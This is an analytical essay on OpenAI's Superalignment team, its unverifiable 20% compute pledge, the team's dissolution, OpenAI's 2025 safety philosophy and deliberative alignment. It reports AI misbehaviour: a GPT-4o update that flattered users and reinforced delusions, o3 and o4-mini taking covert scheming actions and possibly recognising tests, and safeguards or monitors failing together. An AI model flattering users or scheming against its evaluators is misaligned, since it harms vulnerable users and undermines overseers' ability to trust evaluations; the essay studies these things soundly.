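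The senators cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article, but their question was looser than OpenAI's wording. They left out that the 20 percent applied only to compute secured by July 2023, so the promise sounded bigger. They also asked about AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment, which made the promise easier to keep. They requested a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving one by answering yes.

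NDTV (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators that the company would continue to uphold the promise. Kwon still based the commitment on the resources OpenAI "had secured", but replaced the four years with "a multi-year period". He wrote that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, not just to one team. He gave no amount or schedule.

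Altman then posted that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company, "as we said last july". OpenAI's earlier statement had said which computing resources the 20% applied to and set a deadline. Altman's post omitted both, so a casual reader would think he meant a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources.

OpenAI was right that the longer version of its promise did not reserve all the compute for one team. But "safety efforts" is a much broader category than superintelligence alignment. It could include filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, or a search for accounts run by scammers. Both are worthwhile, but in 2023 OpenAI had described such work as separate from the new team's.

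Kwon's answer is also compatible with everything Kahn's sources said. He disputed whom OpenAI had promised the compute to, but did not deny that the Superalignment team had received far less than a fifth. If other teams had used the rest of that fifth to work on aligning superintelligence, OpenAI could have made its case much stronger by naming them and giving a figure.

### What came out in 2026

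Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more specific number in their New Yorker article "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew, the article found that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the article on a podcast that April, in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

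This fits what Kahn's sources said, though some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. On an even schedule, the readings in the table would have given the team 20% or 5% in its first year, well above 1% to 2%. The lower figure does match the schedule that leaves most of the compute for the fourth year. OpenAI dissolved the team long before then, so on that reading most of the compute could only go to other people.

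The age of the hardware matters because a team's share of the chips can be much larger than its share of the computing power. If a company has 5,000 old chips and 5,000 new ones that are three times as fast, a team given 2,000 old chips has a fifth of the chips but only a tenth of the computing power. A promise based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would naturally come to mean old chips by 2026 or 2027, but that hardly justifies giving the team the oldest hardware in its first year.

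According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If OpenAI counts safety-adjacent projects towards the 20%, it can meet the target partly by classifying more of its work as safety-adjacent.

The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI added little about the pledge. Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company came to focus less on research and more on commercial products, Piedmont Exedra reported. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products needed compute but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her testimony supports the complaint about OpenAI's priorities, but her view of compute is hard to reconcile with Superalignment's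 plan, which needed a great deal of it.

When Musk's lawyer tried to bring up the New Yorker article while questioning Altman, the judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case concerned OpenAI's shift from charity to business, so the outcome doesn't show whether the company kept its promise on compute.

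### What a checkable pledge would specify

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to keep the smallest version of its promise. In the invented example, a company that had devoted no compute to alignment for three years could still deliver 0.2C in the fourth by using 2.5% of that year's compute, or 0.8C by using 10%. If OpenAI's compute grew about as fast, it could do either, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is devoting that much to alignment.

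When OpenAI announced the team, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, asked Leike how he would know if he was failing. Leike replied that the team could measure progress on parts of its research, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. Those are sensible ways to track research, but the team also needed to track whether it was getting the resources for it.

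A pledge that outsiders could check would first need to state a quantity. With 10,000 chips in July 2023, OpenAI could have promised at least 4.4 million chip-hours every quarter, which is what 2,000 chips provide when running continuously. It would have to name the type of chip or measure the computation performed, so that it could not meet the target with hardware nobody else wanted. It could still plan to use more compute in the last year, as long as it set a minimum for each quarter before that. To make the promise grow with the company, it could add a percentage of new capacity.

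The pledge would also have to define what the compute is for. Monitoring shows why this is difficult. According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced a new system in August 2026 for monitoring its riskiest work, which added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered. That 20% is relative to the monitored work, not to the company's total compute. If the system covered everything, it would add 20 units to every 100 and make up about 17% of the new total. If it covered half, it would make up about 9%.

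Under Altman's 2024 wording, all of that would count as a safety effort, and OpenAI could reach most of the 20% without doing any new alignment research. The 2023 wording makes this much harder to justify, although a company could argue that monitoring deploys what alignment researchers have developed. Training raises a similar problem, because a company that counted every training run involving RLHF could reach almost any percentage. A better measure would count only the compute that researchers use to develop and test alignment methods, and the compute used to apply those methods would be reported separately.

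The company would need rules for its own decisions too. If the compute belongs to one team, the pledge should specify who gets it if that team closes. If several teams share it, someone has to decide which projects qualify, preferably someone who doesn't need the chips for a product launch. Researchers should be able to use the guaranteed minimum without asking permission, and the company should publish how much compute they requested and received. Outsiders could then tell whether use was low because researchers had asked for little or because managers had refused their requests.

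Finally, someone outside the company would have to see the records, which is more realistic now than it was in 2023. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and a procedure for resolving disputes. Assessors with similar access could compare the quarterly budgets with the logs of which teams used which chips, and publish the total without revealing what the company was building.

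## November 2023 to the end of 2024: the team is dissolved

Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, helped OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever took no part in the team's work for almost six months. He and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had existed for a little over ten months, and said its work would continue elsewhere in the company.

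### The board fires Altman and he returns

The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever sat on the board and led the team responsible for aligning superintelligence, so a dispute about safety was an obvious explanation. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the two men disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to reduce possible harm to the public (Fortune, 2023).

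Helen Toner, another board member, gave a different reason. She told the Wall Street Journal that the firing "wasn't about AI safety" but about a lack of trust, according to Fortune (2023). Testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit mostly supports her account. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of lying consistently and of setting executives against one another. The two explanations overlap somewhat, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it.

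OpenAI's staff rebelled, and Microsoft, its main investor, pressed for Altman's return. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported on 22 November that Altman was coming back with a new board. By then Sutskever had changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman. He testified that he did so because he had not wanted the company to be destroyed, and he criticised his fellow board members for rushing and for their inexperience, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

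The crisis weakened a protection that Altman had described nine months earlier, a nonprofit that could override OpenAI's commercial interests. The board could fire the chief executive, but it could not uphold that decision when the staff and the main investor opposed it. The firing was mainly about trust, so it did not directly test whether a board could stop the release of a dangerous model. But a board that tried to do so would probably face the same opposition.

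In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman ranked research and safety first among the company's immediate priorities and products second. He wrote that Sutskever would leave the board and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work. Nothing seems to have come of these discussions. Kahn's sources told him that Sutskever never returned to work and had no access to what his team was doing.

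The team continued under Leike and published its weak-to-strong paper in December. That month OpenAI also replaced its trust and safety division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Preparedness would assess their risks, and Superalignment, which formally still had an important place in the company, would work on models more intelligent than people.

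### The leaders resign

OpenAI (2024) announced on 14 May that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4, would replace him as chief scientist. Leike posted "I resigned" within hours. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that at least three other people concerned with AI safety had already left that year. Leopold Aschenbrenner had reportedly lost his job for leaking information, while William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had quit.

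Sutskever left on good terms, at least in public. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and he endorsed its leaders by name. He did not cite safety concerns as a reason for leaving, and said he would work on something personally meaningful.

Leike explained his resignation on Friday 17 May. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His best-known complaint was that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had struggled to get enough compute.

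Leike's criticism went beyond his own team's budget. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted his list of the areas that needed much more attention, which included security, monitoring, preparedness, superalignment and the effects of AI on society. Most of the areas besides superalignment matter for releasing the next model safely, so Leike was criticising how OpenAI carried out both parts of its plan.

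OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had dissolved the team. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members to other teams.

It is unclear whether the team ended because its leaders resigned. Kahn reported that OpenAI told the staff about it after Leike resigned, but in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said the integration had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI had begun to break up the team while Leike was still in charge, and this may have been part of what he objected to.

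### The reply from Altman and Brockman

Altman wrote that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. A fuller answer followed on Saturday, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman pointed to the work of releasing GPT-4 safely and to later improvements based on lessons from its deployment.

The two men expected future systems to take actions on behalf of users, which would require much more safety work, including a solution to scalable oversight. They accepted that this might delay releases. Because nobody can foresee every scenario, they wanted "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and safety work that advanced alongside capabilities. They promised to continue safety research aimed at different timescales. They did not mention the automated alignment researcher, the four-year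 deadline or the 20% of compute.

Kahn took the reply to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical work about future ones. That is broadly right, but Superalignment's published work was experimental too. The more important difference is what the experiments can measure. A company can find out within days whether its newest model gives dangerous advice, but it can't test as directly whether a training method would work on a model whose output no human can judge. If managers favour safety projects that give quick, direct feedback, work on superintelligence will tend to lose out even if nobody decides against it.

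Later in May, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman among its leaders. The committee makes recommendations on safety and security decisions for OpenAI's projects. It was not a replacement research team, so Fortune (2024) was misleading when it described the committee as a new team with the same charge as the one Altman had dismantled. The committee has had some effect on releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, according to Lopatto and Field's coverage of the trial.

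### What happened to the staff and their work

The Decoder reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had co-written the company's August 2022 alignment plan, took over Leike's role. He was an obvious choice if OpenAI wanted continuity, but he too had left by late August 2024.

Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Her figures came from Kokotajlo, who said that about 16 of roughly 30 people remained. He had quit in April, so he was relying partly on former colleagues' accounts, and his 30 people were not the same group as the 25 whom OpenAI had reassigned. He thought people were giving up one by one rather than in an organised walkout, but he could not speak for all of them.

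The people who left included Collin Burns, first author on the weak-to-strong paper, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, first author on the study on making solutions easier to check. Jeffrey Wu had also left, so all three people who wrote the August 2022 plan were gone within about two years of publishing it. Code and papers are easy to share, but much of the knowledge of what had failed and what to try next probably left with these people.

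Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining staff moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Kolter testified in 2026 that other teams were doing some of Superalignment's former research and that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. The 200 included an alignment team, but also people who built safeguards, wrote rules for model behaviour and conducted investigations, so the total is a poor guide to how many people were working on superintelligence.

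OpenAI went on reorganising its safety work:

| Team | Main task | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI Readiness | Study the risks of AGI and how to reduce them | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Explain OpenAI's goals to staff and the public, and help keep AGI in line with human interests | OpenAI set it up in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026 |
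| Preparedness | Assess whether models pose catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Mission Alignment was at best a partial successor to Superalignment, though The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called it the successor. Dataconomy gave communication as the reason for creating the team, and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* put its size at six or seven people besides its leader. An OpenAI spokesperson called its disbanding a routine reorganisation.

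Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, testified that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without the kind of work these teams did. The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting her testimony, placed the end of Superalignment in late 2024 too, but news reports from May 2024 leave little doubt that the team ended that month.

The dispute over Preparedness is partly about what counts as a team. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate risks, such as biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that strong research leaders for each of these areas reported to its head of safety. Both accounts could be true if the work continues but no single group is responsible for all of it. The same ambiguity makes it hard to say what became of Superalignment.

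### Where Leike and Sutskever went

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he kept trying to align an automated alignment researcher. He had criticized OpenAI's priorities, but he had not rejected combining this research with commercial products, since Anthropic also sells access to its models.

Sutskever broke more sharply with OpenAI's plan when he cofounded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. At its start, the company ruled out selling any product before it had built a safe superintelligence. It thus kept the goal of the plan's research half but rejected the release half. The company said little at the time about its methods, so it is unclear whether Sutskever also kept the idea of an automated alignment researcher.

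A company without products avoids Superalignment's problem of competing with a chatbot for chips. But it also has no customers to find flaws in its earlier systems, and the public has no chance to get used to AI gradually, which was Altman's main argument for release. If the company kept to this rule until the end, the first system its customers used would be a superintelligence.

Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, still had to pay for compute. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI had needed a lot of money to build a large enough computer, and that donations had brought in only some of it. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he told the judge, according to WIRED. Safe Superintelligence would have to rely on investors willing to wait, and they could lose patience if rivals got ahead.

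Neither man seems to have concluded from his time at OpenAI that the research was a mistake. Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term". Both had led the team, so they had reason to think well of it, but they also could have worked on something else.

### Whether OpenAI dropped the research

One explanation is that OpenAI abandoned its bet on automated alignment research. After May 2024 the company named no team responsible for building the automated researcher by July 2027, and the reply to Leike did not mention that goal. Within three months, most of the people who had designed the programme had left. Kokotajlo told Goldman that staff focused on AGI safety were increasingly marginalised, and that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a chilling effect. He is a critic who had resigned in protest, but the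 departures of so many colleagues fit his account.

The Decoder considered the possibility that OpenAI's managers had cut the team's resources because they had come to believe people were exaggerating the danger from AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested something similar, arguing that people who share a distorted belief in a coming evil adopt more and more extreme views until their organisation sidelines them and they leave.

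There is little evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought this way. The Decoder itself pointed out that Schulman, whom they had just put in charge of alignment, expected AGI fairly soon. Altman and Brockman wrote that the future would be harder than the past and that safety work had to keep up with each new model. Companies have good reasons to say such things in public, but managers who wanted to hear less about AGI probably wouldn't have appointed Schulman.

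OpenAI also published the studies on AI critics and on readable solutions in June and July 2024. This is weak evidence that the research continued, because the team had probably done most of that work before it was dissolved. OpenAI's decision to start using critics like CriticGPT in the training of ChatGPT is better evidence, since it required new work. OpenAI also returned later to the broader goal of an automated researcher. So it did not abandon all of the team's ideas, but it did give up the programme meant to combine them.

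### Whether other teams could continue it

OpenAI said the work would do better as part of its wider research. Holmes took this possibility seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, and Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread the work of safety teams across their companies. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to get resources for safety and a say in decisions.

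Integration makes sense for some of the work. For example, if CriticGPT's developers work alongside the people who collect ratings of ChatGPT's answers, they can see which false criticisms confuse the raters and correct them in the next version. Researchers close to the development of the newest models may also get to use them sooner.

OpenAI made a similar argument in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. According to The Next Web, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that safety should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics thought a safety team inside research would find it harder to delay a product. But this debate is mainly about who can influence a release, and Superalignment had no product to approve or block. It needed researchers and compute for work that might not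 produce results for years.

The training, validation and stress-testing steps of its plan also depended on one another. If one team improved AI critics, another studied the inside of models and a third built tests for deception, all three could do good work without anyone finding out whether the combined methods were reliable enough for an automated researcher. Somebody would also have to make every team follow Leike's rule of keeping training and validation apart.

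Integration could still have worked if OpenAI had made one person responsible for the combined result. OpenAI may have meant Schulman to have that role, but he stayed only about three months. Kolter's testimony supports OpenAI's claim that parts of the research survived, but it does not establish that anyone took over the whole plan in 2024.

### Whether the research was always the weaker half

The way OpenAI had set up the two halves of its plan may also have contributed more to the dissolution than any decision in May 2024. Releasing models brought in revenue and customers. Going by Leike's estimate, about four times as many people had worked on ChatGPT's RLHF alone as were on the Superalignment team when it was dissolved. The alignment research brought in no money, and its results were supposed to matter most for systems that did not exist yet.

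OpenAI's need for funding made this imbalance worse. Hetzner reported that Altman was prepared to lose billions of dollars a year in pursuit of AGI but still had to raise enough money to keep OpenAI running. That meant regularly showing investors better results than Google and other rivals. OpenAI presented GPT-4o, its new flagship model, in the same week that Sutskever and Leike resigned. A manager who had to allocate chips to either that launch or a four-year research project would have had a strong reason to choose the launch.

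Sutskever's influence had partly made up for this weakness. But he had helped to fire Altman, the chief executive, during the board crisis, and the two never restored their working relationship. This may have hurt the team more than an ordinary resignation would have, because the project's main supporter had fallen out with the people who controlled its budget.

The research was vulnerable from the beginning, but its early end was not inevitable. It had real support at first. OpenAI created the team seven months after ChatGPT came out, when it already knew how successful the product was, and put its chief scientist in charge. If Sutskever had stayed out of the attempt to remove Altman, he might have protected the team for years. A commercial company can also support this kind of work, as Anthropic did when it gave Leike a team to pursue the same agenda.

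This explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the timing and the way the work ended. Products had a budget and a large staff that did not depend on one person. After Superalignment lost its most influential leader, it had to compete with products and was likely to lose. OpenAI then kept the parts of the research that were useful elsewhere, such as critic models for ChatGPT's raters, and dropped the programme for aligning an automated researcher.

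### What the dissolution means for the idea

OpenAI dissolved the team about a year before its first milestone, which was due in mid-2025, so the team's end is not evidence that automated alignment research is technically impossible.

The technical evidence was mixed before the resignations, and the resignations did not change it. It therefore does not show that the plan would have worked if OpenAI had kept its promises. With more compute, the team might have solved the harder problems, or learned sooner that its methods did not work.

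The episode counts against Leike's expectation that a company could move compute to alignment if its methods were falling short. At OpenAI, alignment researchers asked for more compute and mostly did not get it.

They were asking for chips on behalf of about 25 people. A workforce of automated alignment researchers could use far more, and by then those chips would be worth more to the rest of the company. OpenAI would have to decide how much chip time to devote to alignment, and in 2024 it had no rule to protect that decision from the demands of its products.

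## 2025: release as a safety method, and a date for an automated researcher

In March 2025, ten months after it dissolved the Superalignment team, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, which presented public release as one of the company's main safety methods. OpenAI kept the idea of using AI to align superintelligence, but no longer attached a team, a deadline or an amount of compute to it. In October it announced a new deadline, this time for an AI system that could do AI research in general.

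### A continuous path to AGI

OpenAI wrote that it used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, a company could learn little from its current models and could only practise for that moment, by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI's example was its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2.

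OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each model is much like the previous one, a company can learn from the model people already use to make the next one safer. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI concluded that, on this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI's change of mind began before 2025, since it had expected a "somewhat continuous" transition as early as August 2022. But in 2023 it also set up a team to prepare for much faster progress, and the 2025 plan had no equivalent.

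OpenAI warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, especially if the training method changes. It also expected that some future models might be too risky for ordinary release. It could then test a model in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or keep it inside the company and release a tool it had developed, an approach that would suit an automated researcher.

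One of OpenAI's five principles was to look for safety methods that improve as models become more capable. Its examples included AI-written critiques, which help people notice flaws, and formal verification, which future AI might make practical at scale. OpenAI was also exploring ways to use compute to improve alignment, for instance by working to understand a model's worst possible behavior. It believed, as it had with Superalignment in 2023, that people could use increased intelligence to align superintelligence, but conceded that this was "not yet proven".

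### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's newest example of such a method was deliberative alignment, which it had introduced three months earlier for reasoning models such as o1. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

In RLHF, raters may follow written safety rules, but the model never sees those rules and has to infer them from many rated examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach a model the rules directly:

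1. Researchers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give the model requests together with the relevant safety rules. It writes reasoning that refers to the rules, then an answer. A reward model with access to the rules filters the results.
3. They delete the rules from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answers, so it has to learn what the rules are.
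4. They use reinforcement learning, with the same reward model giving the scores, to make the reasoning more effective.

People write the rules but do not have to write or rate any answers. In one example, a user disguised a request for a payment method that the police could not trace with a simple letter code. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, recognised the trick, reviewed the rule against helping people break the law, and refused.

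When OpenAI (2024) released o1, it reported that the model gave safe answers to 92% of a difficult set of requests that a model should refuse, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. A model could get a perfect score on that test by refusing everything, so OpenAI also tested both models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. o1 answered 94% of these and GPT-4o answered 92.4%.

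o1 was also a more capable model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. OpenAI later ran a cleaner test, training versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against scheming. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

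These results support a limited version of OpenAI's claim, since a model that reasons better can apply a written rule better to an unusual case. But people must be able to write the rule, and the reward model must be able to detect whether an answer follows it. Both are fairly easy for a rule against helping criminals, but much harder for an instruction to find the experiment most likely to reveal whether the next model is deceptive, which is the kind of work an automated alignment researcher would do.

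In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz called deliberative alignment great for everyday safety but predicted disaster if a very capable model applied any fixed set of rules to situations far from its training. He also worried that people could copy their understanding into a series of stronger models but not improve it. That would be a problem for Leike's plan to have each model help align the next.

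### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2. He praised most of the March statement but accused the company of rewriting GPT-2's history. He said that none of the caution had depended on AGI arriving suddenly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which he considered iterative deployment already.

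The record supports Brundage, because OpenAI attributed its caution in 2019 to the risk of misuse. OpenAI has since softened the passage. In an earlier version, quoted by Mowshowitz, it called the caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release" the model. It now calls the caution "outsized" and writes that it "initially" didn't release the model, but it still gives GPT-2 as an example of the old way of thinking.

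Brundage cared about the history because he thought OpenAI was using it to shift the burden of proof. If people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, the next person who wants to delay a model may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. This reading is somewhat harsh, because OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises. Still, the statement leaves the criteria for release to other documents, especially the company's framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the time being, provided a company also uses it to find out when to stop.

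### Whether continuous progress is slow enough

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay that MIRI published but that represents only its author's views, criticised OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". In AI forecasting, the word usually means that progress follows an existing trend, which can be very steep. OpenAI itself expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thought the resulting world would differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. Being able to predict such a large change does not make it manageable.

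This seems right, and it helps to separate how smooth progress is from how fast it is. Suppose a company needs $T$ months to release a model, notice a problem and work out a solution, while some measure of capability doubles every $D$ months. By then, the newest model is ahead of the one the company learned from by a factor of

$$2^{T/D}$$

If $T$ is six months and capability doubles once a year, the factor is about 1.4, and most lessons probably still apply. If capability doubles every month, the factor is 64. Progress is equally smooth in both cases, so OpenAI's argument depends on how quickly the company can learn compared with how quickly its models improve. The company gave no estimate of either.

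Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another.

The MIRI essay also objected to learning by building. OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and find out, but the essay argued that scientists can use evidence they already have and are not obliged to run an experiment that might kill everyone. It argued that nobody knows how to make an AI system that reliably tries to solve alignment, and that a system capable enough to help might already be too dangerous, as OpenAI had acknowledged in 2022. The essay said OpenAI should prove its assumptions before acting on them.

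For current models, this criticism goes too far. OpenAI wrote that it would not rely on theory alone, which does not rule out theory, and it planned to study some dangerous behavior in secure environments. Experiments have also taught researchers things that would have been hard to predict, such as how poorly a large model learned human preferences from a small supervisor. The criticism is much stronger for a model whose first serious failure might be irreversible, because trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. OpenAI said new evidence might change its approach, but it did not say what it would do if using AI to align superintelligence failed.

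### Whether AI will stay a tool

Mowshowitz disagreed most with OpenAI's unstated assumption that AI would remain a "mere tool" under human direction. He thought this was possible in theory but that competition would make it almost impossible in practice. He expected people to give AI systems goals, let them act as agents, and take humans out of the process once humans no longer contributed anything.

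Suppose an AI system finishes a task in one minute and a human needs an hour to approve it. A company that drops the approval step can finish 61 tasks in the time a rival that keeps it finishes one. People can lose control over more and more decisions this way, even if no one misuses the system and it isn't misaligned.

OpenAI listed human control among its principles and acknowledged that many solutions would require complex coordination. But the technical measures it proposed, such as remote monitoring and reliable fail-safes, only help organisations that want to keep control. Mowshowitz's objection therefore applies even if both parts of OpenAI's plan succeed.

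Mowshowitz also doubted that OpenAI could rely on several layers of safeguards. If five safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. But he expected that a model capable of getting around one safeguard would usually get around the others too, so the last four might add only as much protection as one. All five would then fail together once in 100 cases. OpenAI found out the following month that safeguards can also fail together for a much more ordinary reason.

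### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combined several reward signals, such as those for correct answers, safety and what users like. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

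Some invented scores illustrate how this can happen:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main reward signal | 8 | 6 |
| Users' thumbs | 4 | 9 |
| Total if thumbs count for 10% | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Total if thumbs count for 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

Neither signal has changed its verdict on either answer, but at the higher weight training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users then tried the new version and liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that these users also came back to ChatGPT more often.

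The user trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so a model trained to please users would do well on it. Leike had wanted to keep training and validation separate for this reason, although he was thinking of models that deceive their developers.

Human judgement was the only check that worked. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it.

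In either case, OpenAI already knew about the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for model behavior had a section against sycophancy. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it warned that training models to satisfy users could make them overly agreeable. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Users noticed within hours. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

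The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when they were hard to measure and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These were sensible changes. The episode is fairly good evidence for iterative deployment, because real use revealed a flaw that the company's tests had missed, although the company could have caught it earlier by listening to its own staff.

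### Harms that took months to notice

The rollback did not fix everything. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which it wanted to keep for its gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had posted that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version was one of them. A rollback only helps if the earlier model doesn't have the same flaw. In a continuous world the earlier model often will have it, because successive models are similar enough that lessons from one apply to the next, and similar models tend to share faults.

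The first signs of more serious harm had appeared in March, when users emailed Altman to say that ChatGPT had explained the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how often the chatbot caused the crisis. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people, though some would have shown such signs without ChatGPT.

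In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts found it safer. So the company again learned from release, but it took about five months instead of five days. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, a measure much like the one the company had wrongly relied on in April.

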